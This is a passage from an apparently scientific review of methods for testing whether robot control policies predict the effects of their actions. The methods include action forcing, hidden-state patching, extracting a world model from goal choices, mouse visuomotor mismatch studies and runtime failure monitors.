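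In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) measured whether the predicted future fits the predicted actions in policies that output both actions and images. They found that this consistency separates successful from failed attempts on many tasks. Checking it is useful for warning of failure while the robot runs, but it can't replace substituting a different action, because an imagine-then-execute policy would also pass.

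### Forcing the actions of a policy that predicts nothing

A VLA such as π0.5 outputs no future image, so experimenters have to look for the prediction in something else the network computes after the action. One candidate is the rest of the action chunk. Suppose a policy is about to emit sixteen commands that carry a cup to the sink. The experimenters fix the first four, opening the gripper on the fourth, and let the policy fill in the other twelve without a new image. If those twelve move the arm down toward the cup instead of on to the sink, the policy has responded to a drop it hasn't observed.

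To measure whether the policy is correct, the experimenters then execute the four forced commands, give the policy the resulting real image, and record its next twelve commands. A policy that anticipated the drop should choose similar commands in both cases.

Engineers already force parts of chunks for other reasons. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Real-Time Chunking, in which the robot follows a committed run of commands so that it can keep moving while the policy generates the next chunk.

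Later commands could also change just because certain commands tend to follow one another in the demonstrations. For example, operators often move the hand up and away after opening the gripper, whatever happened to the cup. The control is to force the gripper open in situations where opening it has different effects. A cup held in mid-air falls, a cup resting on a shelf stays where it is, and with an empty hand nothing happens. A policy that had only learned which command usually follows another would continue the same way in all three. But the image shows the policy which situation it is in, so it might have learned a separate habit for each. The test is therefore more convincing in situations that the demonstrations don't include.

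The other approach is patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the network into another. Grant and colleagues came close to this when they injected π0.5's hidden states from one task into another scene. They measured the arm's movement, so the experiment shows that those states control the action, but not whether the policy predicts any effects of that action.

To test for prediction, experimenters would patch in the representation of a different command and use a probe to read the expected movement of the cup. The probe could again calculate that movement itself, so the earlier test with a cup that is only sometimes held also applies. They would patch once with the cup in the hand and once without, and check whether a linear probe's reading changes with the command only when the cup is held. A null result would be weak evidence against a forward model in OpenVLA, because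 OpenVLA determines its command at the very end of its computation, which leaves little of the network to compute the consequence.

### Substitutes that the model has never met

The policy wouldn't have chosen the substituted action, so the training data seldom contain anything like it. If the prediction is wrong, the model may not have learned the effects of its actions, or it may have learned them only for actions common in training. Unfamiliar input can also change the output arbitrarily, which raises the sensitivity score even if the model hasn't learned what the action does.

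Park and colleagues measured how much an unfamiliar combination of robot pose and target position can affect a prediction, although they moved the object instead of changing the action. Their WAMs had learned from demonstrations with stationary targets. Early in the demonstrations, the same pose appears with targets in many places. Later, each pose appears only with the target the arm was heading for. The researchers shifted the target and measured the gain, which is how far the predicted grasp moved in the direction of the shift, divided by the size of the shift. A gain of 1 means the predicted grasp follows the target.

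In one policy, the mean gain was 0.885 at the starting pose and 0.063 after the robot had executed 48 actions. Someone who tested only at the later moment would conclude that the policy ignores the object's position, the opposite of what they would conclude from testing only at the start. Park and colleagues restored much of the behaviour by editing the policy's input to show the shifted target with the robot's familiar starting pose.

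Experimenters can take the substitute action from something the demonstrators did in nearly the same situation. LIBERO's Goal suite suits this well because its ten tasks share one scene, so an action chunk from another task is a familiar movement in a familiar scene with a different consequence. If the experimenters leave the original instruction in place, the predicted future will show the original outcome if the model follows the instruction and the new outcome if it follows the action.

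It also helps if experimenters start from the policy's own action and move away from it in steps, as Pan and colleagues did with blended chunks and Xu and colleagues did with alterations of increasing strength. If the prediction error grows gradually with distance, the model is probably reaching the limits of its training data. That explanation is much less likely if the error is already large at the first small step.

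Altered actions that still succeed are another useful control, because they are unusual but harmless. Xu and colleagues had 1,196 of them. After the repair, Cosmos Policy better distinguished failing wrist tilts from harmless ones, with AUROC rising from 0.41 to 0.72. But the share of harmless tilts that it valued as failures also rose, from 35.0% to 68.4%. It had partly learned to treat a tilted wrist as a sign of failure. When the researchers compared only replays with the same alteration at the same strength, average AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so associating particular alterations with failure doesn't explain the whole improvement.

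Some developers instead broaden the training data so that the substituted actions are no longer unfamiliar to the model. *OnlineWM* (2026) compares a world model's predictions with a simulator's to find the actions whose effects the model mispredicts, then trains it on counterfactual versions of those actions. *OpenWAM* examines how much such counterfactual examples add to forward and inverse models trained on demonstrations. This training improves the model under test but also changes it. To assess an existing policy, experimenters have to choose substitutes that fit its experience and report how far each one is from the actions the policy normally takes.

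## Inferring a transition model from a policy's choices among goals

An experimenter needs a predicted future to substitute an action and check the result, but many policies output only commands. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this for agents that can pursue many different goals. If such an agent is competent enough, an experimenter can infer from its choices among goals how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, without reading its hidden states or watching it carry out any action.

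### The setting and the theorem

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the whole state. The experimenter wants to recover the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Together they form a forward model with states in place of observations. The probabilities stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

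A goal consists of sub-goals. Each sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and "or" can join several sequences into a composite goal. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

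The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

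|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a true probability of 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.15 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Deep goals can compensate for a poor agent, since even with δ = 0.9 the bound is 0.14 at depth 201. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If a cup slips once in a hundred grasps, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that cups can slip.

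### How the extraction works

Suppose a push to the right moves a cup from the middle of a table to the right-hand end with probability 0.7, and otherwise the cup stays where it is. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability can infer it from a competent agent's choices among goals.

1. Pick the transition to measure (cup in the middle, push right, cup at the end), a number of tries, here ten, and some other action, here a push to the left.
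2. Write goal A: push right now, then make ten tries, in which the cup reaches the end at most k times. Each try means getting the cup back to the middle and pushing it right.
3. Write goal B: push left now, then make ten tries, in which the cup reaches the end more than k times.
4. Give the agent the composite goal "A or B" and record only its first action. The two goals begin with different pushes, so the first push shows which one the agent is pursuing.
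5. Repeat with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the first push changes from left to right. If this happens at k*, the estimate is (k* − ½)/10.

Nothing the agent does between tries changes the chance that a push succeeds, so the agent's best chance at each goal follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in ten tries.

| k | Best chance of at most k successes | Best chance of more than k | Better first push |
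|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | left |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | left |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | right |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | right |

The choice switches at seven, so the estimate is 0.65. With ten tries the method can't be much more precise, because any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 makes the choice switch at the same point. More tries narrow that range.

The example also shows why the agent doesn't have to be perfect. An agent that pushed left at k = 7 would succeed with probability 0.383, when 0.617 was possible, a shortfall of 38%. An agent with δ below 0.38 can't fall that far short, so it has to switch at seven. With δ = 0.4, it might switch at eight, and the estimate would be 0.75.

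Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each try. The composite goal is also very wide, since "at most seven of ten" covers 968 different orders of success and failure. Richens and colleagues therefore give a simpler version in which each composite goal offers only two sequences. The experimenter first finds out whether success or failure is more likely on a single try. If it is success, the agent then chooses between ten successes in a row, with probability 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, and k failures in a row. Two failures have probability 0.09 and three have 0.027, so the agent switches to the ten successes at k = 3. Using the midpoint between two and three, solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.72. Cifuentes (2026) later proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that two-sequence goals are enough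 in general, with an error that shrinks roughly as log n / n.

### What the experiments recovered

Richens and colleagues tried the simpler version in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the extracted probabilities for three of those amounts.

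| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error up to a depth of about 50 and hardly at all after that. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. The extraction therefore seems to recover what each agent learned, including its mistakes.

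None of the agents met the theorem's condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The extraction still worked, and its error fell as the agents became competent on average at deeper goals. The condition is therefore stricter than the method needs, at least in a world this small.

However, these agents were designed to have a model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its random steps and planned with them. The extraction algorithm had no access to those estimates, so the experiment is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't test the more interesting claim that an agent trained without any model ends up with one.

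Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the condition itself. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy without memory falls short by more than δ at some goal, perhaps a very deep one. This is less damaging to the extraction than it sounds, because the proof by Richens and colleagues needs competence at only n composite goals for each transition.

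Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. Their agent chooses between a goal of exactly r successes and a goal of exactly r + 1. In the cup example it switches to the lower goal at r = 7, because seven successes (0.267) are more likely than eight (0.233), and the estimate is 7.5/11 = 0.68. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it checks a policy against a simulator whose physics the experimenter already knows. Certifying transitions separately suits robotics quite well, since a policy could have an accurate model of grasping cups and none of spilled water. Lu and colleagues also prove that outside the certified transitions, any model fitted to the agent's choices must differ from the real dynamics.

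### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals that must be achieved at the next step, its choices place no bound on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

Suppose the goal is to have the cup at the right-hand end after one action. Pushing right achieves this with probability 0.7 and pushing left with probability 0.1, so the agent pushes right. It would also push right if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. To act optimally, it only has to identify the best action for each target. The proof uses the extreme case of a world where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any value of the probability.

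The choices of an agent like this still show that a push to the right is at least as likely as a push to the left to get the cup to the end. This ranking would be enough to act well, but it contains much less information than a forward model. An agent trained for one purpose may also reveal little. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy that is optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about its environment, and measures how much it does contain.

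### Whether the model is inside the policy

The estimate of 0.65 comes from comparing the agent's answers to several goals. Researchers disagree about whether the policy represents an estimate obtained this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, raises the objection about an earlier theorem of the same kind, which concerned agents that adapt to changed environments. It notes that the theorem leaves open "how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent".

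A policy that reads its actions from a lookup table could pass the test perfectly without predicting where the cup will go. Someone who knows that the cup moves 70% of the time could write the table, with "push left" for every k up to six and "push right" for every k from seven upwards. When the policy receives the goal for k = 7, it reads only the entry "push right", which doesn't contain the number 0.7.

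Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the policy, but not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. By "contain" they mean that anyone who has the policy and knows it is competent could calculate the transition probabilities without observing the world further. The lookup table contains a model in this sense, because whoever filled it in had to know the 0.7 or something equivalent. How much the word "model" should cover is partly a matter of convention. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and allows that even a policy that only outputs actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

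They also consider their method better than probing hidden states, where it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. This seems right. The OpenVLA probes were trained on recordings of what happened next, so they could have learned the physics from the recordings. The extraction algorithm receives only the agent's choices, so the 0.7 must have come from them. The experimenter supplies the binomial arithmetic, but that doesn't depend on how the cup behaves.

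The method relies on knowing that the agent is competent, because the algorithm returns an estimate for any policy. For example, a policy that always pushes right would appear to switch at k = 1, and the algorithm would return a probability of 0.05. Two checks give partial protection. The choice should switch only once as k rises, and the estimates for all possible outcomes of an action should add up to about 1. The policy that always pushes right passes the first check but fails the second.

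One variant doesn't require knowing how competent the agent is in the real world. It instead assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, and the same algorithm then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. This would help identify a robot's wrong expectations. But because the variant assumes that the agent has a model, its results can't be evidence that the agent has one.

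Richens and colleagues make a similar objection of circularity to studies in which researchers alter a network's internal representation of the world and check that its behaviour changes to match. They argue that expecting sensible behaviour after such a change already assumes a causal model. That may be true of some studies, but it doesn't seem to be true of the erasure experiments on Fast-WAM, in which the researchers measured how much the commands changed and could easily have found no effect.

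So a successful extraction would be good evidence that a policy encodes a forward model and that this model depends correctly on the action, because the experimenter gets a separate estimate for each action. It would be weak evidence that the policy uses a forecast while it runs, because the lookup table also passes, and a large network could in principle store its answers in much the same way.

### Trying it on a robot policy

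A robot policy that follows instructions is very different from the agent in the theorem. *Motus* (2025) describes the usual training objective as imitating an expert's recorded actions, which does not require the policy to compare its chances of achieving different goals.

The instructions are probably the biggest obstacle. Robot datasets contain sentences like "put the cup in the sink", but nothing like "push the cup ten times so that it moves at most seven times". Many of the goals also require failure. Even the simple version includes three failed pushes in a row, and demonstrators don't normally try to fail. Given such an instruction, a policy might well ignore the strange part and do something familiar, and the algorithm would still turn its choices into probabilities. The experimenter couldn't tell whether a wrong estimate came from a bad model or a misread goal. *Math for AI safety*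 points out that many pairings of a model with a goal produce the same behaviour. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the goal in advance, which works only if the policy pursues the goal as written.

Neither theorem establishes whether competence at ordinary instructions, such as "put the cup in the sink", implies a forward model. Such an instruction has a depth of n = 1, where the error bound is uninformative because it divides by n − 1. The negative result covers only goals that the next action must achieve, and putting a cup in the sink takes hundreds of motor commands.

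Cifuentes later extended the theorem to policies that choose at random, which matters because many robot policies build each action chunk from random noise. The extension requires δ to be below one half, and the cup example shows why. An agent that flips a coin for its first push and then carries out the ten tries succeeds exactly half the time, whatever the true probability is. It therefore never falls more than 50% short of the best possible policy, even though we can't infer anything about that probability from its choices.

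Cifuentes also shows that the theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the world, provided the goals refer to the real state, as instructions about cups and sinks do. If the goals refer to observations instead, as when a robot has to match a target image, the result can fail. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, a policy can be optimal without having learned any of the transition probabilities. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of how observations change, which is closer to the forward model a robot would need. They assume the experimenter can reset the episode and repeat the same history, at least approximately, which is easy in a simulator. Resets would also help with broken cups, which violate the original assumption that every state can be reached from every other.

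No one appears to have published an attempt to run the extraction on an instruction-following robot policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, with an experiment on Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. They extract the model from the agent's Q-values (numerical estimates of how well each action will turn out for each goal) instead of from its choices.

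A Q-value should equal the expected reward at the next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the values until this equation holds for the world's actual transitions, whereas Letcher and colleagues keep the values fixed and adjust a model of the next state until it holds. One goal may not be enough to identify the next state. If the goal is to get a cup to position 5, and the values imply that a push will leave it two steps away, the cup could end up at 3 or at 7. The values for a second goal at position 0 distinguish these outcomes, because 3 and 7 are at different distances from 0.

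On Reacher, four goals were enough to extract an accurate model. The agent had been rewarded only for positions, yet Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model to reach particular joint speeds, and those policies did almost as well as possible on the real task. Across their experiments, agents that performed better also had more accurate models (rank correlation 0.98). These agents learned without building an explicit model, unlike those Richens and colleagues tested, so the results are better evidence that training on several goals can lead an agent to learn a transition model.

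The method doesn't carry over directly to a VLA trained by imitation, because such a policy has no Q-values. Reacher also involves no objects that can slip or fall. Cosmos Policy does output values, but the released version gave almost the same value to actions that failed and actions that succeeded. A transition model extracted from those values would presumably predict that bad grasps work. Agents trained to follow arbitrary temporal-logic goals, the formal kind used in the theorem, might be easier to test first, and Richens and colleagues suggest testing them.

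## Measuring prediction error when sensory feedback is disturbed

A policy that predicts the sensory effects of its commands can compare each prediction with the next sensor readings. Breaking the link between command and feedback should then produce an error signal somewhere inside the policy. For example, if the arm lifts a cup while the camera keeps sending the same image, the image won't match the prediction.

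A response to the frozen picture is not enough evidence of prediction, because a network can also respond to an image just because it is unusual. The experimenter has to keep the images the same and change the command. An unchanging picture fits a command to stay still but not a command to lift, so a signal that appears only after the lift command must depend on the command. Neuroscientists have spent more than a decade working out how to make this comparison in mice.

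### Halting the visual flow of a running mouse

In 2012, Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener recorded from the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They found neurons there that respond when the scenery stops while the mouse is still running.

The review *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* describes an experiment in which a mouse runs on a ball that turns in one dimension, facing a curved screen that shows a virtual tunnel. In the closed-loop condition, the ball's motion controls the picture, so the walls move past as the mouse runs. The picture occasionally stops for one second, and a subset of neurons responds with a surge of activity called the mismatch response. In the open-loop condition, the screen replays the visual flow from an earlier trial, regardless of how the mouse moves. The same halts produced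 smaller responses when the experimenters replayed them to a stationary mouse, so the picture alone doesn't explain the surge.

Early studies classified around 10% of active neurons as mismatch neurons, according to *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (Muzzu and Saleem, 2023). The share ranges from 5% to 39% across studies, partly because researchers use different criteria. A common criterion requires a neuron to become more active when the visual flow stops, and to respond at least twice as strongly when the mouse is running.

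Several findings suggest that these neurons compute a prediction error. Their activity grows as the speed that running predicts increasingly exceeds the speed on the screen. Jordan and Keller (2020), in *Opposing Influence of Top-down and Bottom-up Input on Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, recorded from inside individual neurons in the upper layers of V1 and concluded that they compute a difference between top-down and bottom-up input. The response also seems to depend on learning. Widmer and colleagues (2022) report that mice raised without any coupling between movement and visual feedback lack mismatch responses until they experience normal coupling.

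### Neurons that prefer a still picture

A neuron could also meet the criterion without predicting anything. Suppose it fires at a rate of 2 when a pattern drifts past and 6 when the pattern stands still, and running doubles both rates. Halting the pattern then raises its rate by 4 in a stationary mouse and by 8 in a running one. Because the response is stronger during running, the neuron counts as a mismatch neuron.

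*Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* (Muzzu and Saleem, 2021) tested whether real neurons behave like this. Mice saw striped patterns that drifted at a constant speed, and on a random quarter of trials the pattern stopped for one second. Of 1,019 recorded neurons, 60% responded reliably to the halt, 345 by increasing their activity and 270 by decreasing it. By the usual criterion, 13% were mismatch neurons, even though the mice's running had never controlled the pattern.

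Muzzu and Saleem also varied the direction of the drift. A running mouse should expect the scene to flow from front to back, so a prediction error should be largest when that flow stops. But the population responded about equally strongly to halts in all eight directions. The neurons that became more active at a halt mostly responded more to still patterns than to moving ones, as in the example above. Muzzu and Saleem note that these results don't rule out prediction errors in mice that have learned to expect coupling. But the results show that we can't identify a prediction error by comparing a running mouse with a stationary one.

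A stricter comparison has the mouse run in both conditions. In one, its running drives the picture, and in the other, the screen replays a recording. Vasilevskaya, Widmer and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Locomotion-induced gain of visual responses cannot explain visuomotor mismatch responses*, using data from mice raised in the dark. One group's only visual experience was six two-hour sessions in a virtual world coupled to their running. In these mice, the neural population responded more strongly when the picture halted in the coupled condition than when it halted in the replay. In the other group, which had seen only an uncoupled virtual world, the two responses were about the same.

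The second group also responded more strongly to halts while running than while stationary. The older comparison would therefore have indicated a prediction error even in animals that had never been able to learn how running changes what they see. Muzzu and Saleem accept the first group's result as a convincing demonstration for the population of neurons. They add that nobody had applied the stricter comparison to individual neurons, and that the share of true mismatch neurons in normally raised mice is still unknown and probably smaller than earlier estimates.

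The stricter comparison can also miss a prediction. Suppose a neuron subtracts the visible speed from the running speed, and the mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second. In the coupled condition, the walls also move at 20, so halting them raises the difference from 0 to 20. In the replay, the walls might be moving at 15, so halting them raises it from 5 to 20. The neuron responds a little less in the replay, although it computes the same error in both conditions. So if the responses differ only slightly, the neuron might still be subtracting. A large difference probably means the mouse has also learned that the picture no longer follows its running, and relies on that prediction less.

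People also respond when visual feedback halts. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026), participants walked through a virtual corridor while wearing a headset and eight scalp electrodes. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the corridor stopped following their movement for half a second. The electrodes over the visual cortex recorded a strong response that peaked after 180 milliseconds. The response to the halts was much smaller when participants watched a replay of the same visual flow.

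The participants sat on a chair during the replay, so this experiment relies on the older comparison that Muzzu and Saleem criticised. Solyga and colleagues partly answer that criticism. After each halt, the picture jumped to the participant's current position and began to move again, and the response to this jump was similar whether participants walked or sat. Walking therefore doesn't amplify every visual response, though it might still amplify the response to a halt. The replay normally came second, when participants might have grown used to the halts, so another group watched the previous participant's recording first and then walked. The mismatch response was still larger than the response to the replay.

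Mismatch responses don't appear everywhere in the brain. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* reports finding no visual mismatch responses in the auditory cortex. *Layer-specific integration of locomotion and sensory information in mouse barrel cortex* reports that, in the area that processes touch from the whiskers, stopping a moving texture while mice ran raised the activity of 19 of 420 upper-layer neurons and lowered that of 52. Someone searching a robot policy for an error signal could easily miss it by recording from only one layer.

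### Comparing a policy's predicted frames with the ones it receives

A WAM that generates images makes an explicit prediction that experimenters can compare with the next camera frames. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov et al., 2026) made this comparison on the 50 two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, using a policy that outputs a video of each action chunk together with the commands. Each time the policy replanned, the researchers compared the head-camera frames the policy had predicted with those that arrived after the robot executed the chunk.

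The baseline repeated the last observed frame. In successful episodes with familiar scenes, the policy's predictions beat it by a median of 9.6 decibels, so their squared error was about nine times smaller. This is a good result for the video model, but any model that can predict that the arm will move towards a block would beat this baseline, even a passive predictor that receives the instruction but no command. A more informative baseline would be the same model's prediction for a different action chunk starting at the same moment. If the received frames were no closer to the prediction for the executed chunk than to that one, the 9.6 decibels would be little evidence that the model predicts the effects of commands.

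Sidorov and colleagues then checked whether prediction error is related to success. They measured the error with LPIPS, a learned metric of how different two images look, and averaged it over each episode.

| Scenes | Success when predictions were accurate | Success when predictions were poor |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86–96%, for all but the worst 6% of episodes | not stated as a single figure |
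| Randomised | 85% in the most accurate group | 27% in the least accurate group |

The randomised scenes had new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, and a third of those episodes fell into the group with the least accurate predictions. When accuracy was measured over only the first 100 steps, randomised episodes with accurate predictions succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so poor predictions weren't just a by-product of failing.

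An unfamiliar background could produce this pattern even in a policy that has not learned the effects of its actions. A strange tablecloth might both blur the generated video and make the policy misplace its hand, without either problem causing the other. The experimenters could check this by having the policy predict the result of holding still in the same scene. If the prediction error is large even then, the scene accounts for much of it.

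Sidorov and colleagues reviewed 20 randomly chosen failures in each setting. In familiar scenes, the predicted frames matched the executed ones in 19 of the 20 failures, including the bad outcome. For example, the policy predicted that it would fail to release a block, or that it would stack blocks in the wrong order. They conclude that the policy correctly predicts the effects of its actions but still chooses the wrong actions. In randomised scenes, they attribute 13 of the 20 failures to how the policy perceives the changed scene.

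Those 13 failures may include two kinds. In the first, the outcome differed from what the policy predicted. In the second, the policy grasped the wrong object and had predicted that it would, which produces little prediction error. If any failures were of the second kind, the prediction was wrong in fewer than 13.

GreenWAM's accurate predictions of failure don't necessarily contradict the findings about Cosmos Policy, which assigned almost equal values to failing and successful actions, because the tests differed. Xu and colleagues altered the commands, while GreenWAM predicted the results of its own commands, which are the easiest to predict. Each GreenWAM prediction also covers only one chunk, so the policy can predict that the next block will land on the wrong one just before placing it, without having predicted the mistake when the task began. Finally, the procedure doesn't compare the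 predicted image with the instruction, so a policy can predict its own failure perfectly and still continue.

### Warning signals inside OpenVLA

The researchers worked outside the policy to calculate the gap between GreenWAM's predicted and received frames. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for signs of coming failure inside a policy. They ran a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO's Long suite for 20 episodes on each of five tasks, then repeated the episodes with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. The success rate fell from 57% to 17%.

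They trained a linear probe on the activations of one layer at a time to recognise the steps just before a failure. They set the time of failure at the first sign that the robot had taken the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or at the timeout if none of these occurred. They labelled the 15 steps before that time as positive examples. On failed episodes with the rectangle, a probe on layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.972, so it nearly always gave a step near the failure a higher score than an earlier step. A baseline that measured how much the commands changed when the image shook slightly got 0.496, no better than guessing.

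The probe must be detecting something that changes during the episode, not just the black rectangle, because the rectangle is in the image at every step the test compares, both before and inside the warning window.

The signal in OpenVLA's hidden states can't be a prediction error about the result of a command, because OpenVLA has no memory of its earlier predictions or commands. If experimenters replayed the images from a failed episode, the hidden states would be the same whether or not OpenVLA had been moving the arm. Neuroscientists argue about this replay control in mice, but for OpenVLA the difference between the two conditions is zero by design.

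The probe more likely recognises situations in which this policy tends to get stuck. When an episode ends by timeout, the warning window is just the end of the episode, which the probe could identify because an arm that has been hovering beside a bowl for a long time looks different from one that has just set out. The training and test episodes also share the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have been trained on almost the same stuck arm. Mahato and Ren describe the result as a retrospective separation of steps, not a prediction on independent episodes.

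Without retraining, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 on episodes in which the camera image shifted. This is still above chance, which suggests that some of what the probe detects is common to both disturbances. A change of colour produced no failures in 100 episodes, so it couldn't test the probe. That result is odd because the same policy failed 43 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images, so the runs may have differed in some other way.

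The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were unaltered. This is partly because the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on the same unaltered runs, so about one step in twenty had to exceed it. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA often fails with unaltered images too. Still, a robot that stopped at each warning would stop about three times per task, too often to be of much use.

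Other signals from inside policies have similar limits. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla found that the best internal predictor of π0.5's failures on LIBERO was how confidently a probe could decode the direction of the upcoming movement. That confidence measures whether the policy has settled on a command, without checking what the last command did.

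### Using the gap as an alarm

Different kinds of failure monitor detect different events. Some flag an image that is unusual, while others flag an image that does not match the forecast for the command the robot just carried out. The table compares these two kinds.

| What happens | Is the image unusual? | Does it contradict the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Glue holds the cup to the table when the arm lifts | no | yes |
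| A patterned cloth covers the table from the start | yes | no, if the forecast includes the cloth |
| Something blocks the camera in the middle of a lift | yes | yes |
| The robot puts the cup on the wrong shelf, as it predicted | no | no |

The first row shows why prediction error is useful. An image of a hand above a cup on a table is common in demonstrations, and it is wrong here only because the hand has just closed and lifted. The last row is the GreenWAM result, in which most failures in familiar scenes produced hardly any prediction error. A monitor that relied only on that error would have missed them.

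FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm only if the observation is unusual and the policy's commands are also highly uncertain. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, and FIPER still predicted 91% of failures. An alarm that needs only one sign catches failures sooner but interrupts more successful episodes. FIPER's designers recommend this version where a failure could hurt somebody. FIPER doesn't forecast outcomes, so its high detection rate shows that a useful warning doesn't require a forward model. A robot's stopping at the right moment is therefore not evidence that it has one.

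Monitors that do use a forecast need a threshold, because no prediction is exact. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a common approach. A detector takes a window w of recent observations and commands and calculates a score f(w), which is larger the further the window departs from normal execution. It raises an alarm whenever

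f(w) > λ

and the researchers choose λ from the scores of successful runs. A standard way of doing this, called conformal prediction, works as follows. Run the robot successfully 99 times, note the highest score in each run, and set λ to the 95th value in ascending order. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The guarantee says nothing about how many failures the detector will miss, and it lapses when the conditions change. Changed conditions are also when an alarm matters most.

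Because f(w) takes both observations and commands, such a detector could in principle flag images that no longer fit the commands. It could also score only the images, as a passive predictor would. Shuffling the commands within the window while leaving the images unchanged would distinguish these cases.

The same gap can also determine when a robot should replan. Replanning more often can reduce success. GreenWAM's success in familiar scenes fell by 14.8% when the robot executed 8 commands before replanning instead of 16. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses the gap to set how many commands the robot executes before it replans. A small verifier network takes the planned commands, the predicted images, the real images and the instruction, and determines whether the robot can rely on the rest of the plan. The robot therefore executes more commands before replanning when events are predictable.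 *When to Trust Imagination* tests the method on RoboTwin and on a physical robot.

This arrangement comes closer than most to what the mouse experiments test for, because the system's behaviour depends on whether a forecast came true. But the verifier also receives the instruction and the real images, so it might learn that grasping is difficult and call for short stretches whenever the hand nears an object. An experimenter could test this by giving it predicted images from an equally difficult moment in another episode. The verifier should reject them if it checks the forecast, but not if it only recognises difficult moments.

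The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other systems that make forecasts during execution. Feedback World Model uses the observed next state to correct the predictor before it guides the policy again, instead of changing the plan. Foresight learns to monitor a world model's internal states over long episodes from labels that record only whether each episode succeeded. The survey concludes that the difference between an imagined and an observed execution is a control signal.

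*JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a policy that outputs a compact representation of the future along with its commands. Comparing that prediction with the representation of what the robot then observes adds very little computation, since it takes one pass through an image encoder and no second model. Its developers haven't yet compared this check with other monitors. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on successful and failed episodes to recognise risk in the current image. A second network predicts what the detector's representation will be after a proposed action, so the robot can estimate the danger before it moves. Training on failures should help here, because models trained mostly on successes often predict that a bad grasp will work.

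In ReAP and most similar systems, a model that engineers added to the policy makes the forecast. An accurate alarm therefore shows that the monitor has learned what commands do, but not whether the policy has. If the monitor reuses the policy's own predictions, as in *When to Trust Imagination*, the comparison does test those predictions, although the policy doesn't make the comparison itself.

### A replay control for robot policies

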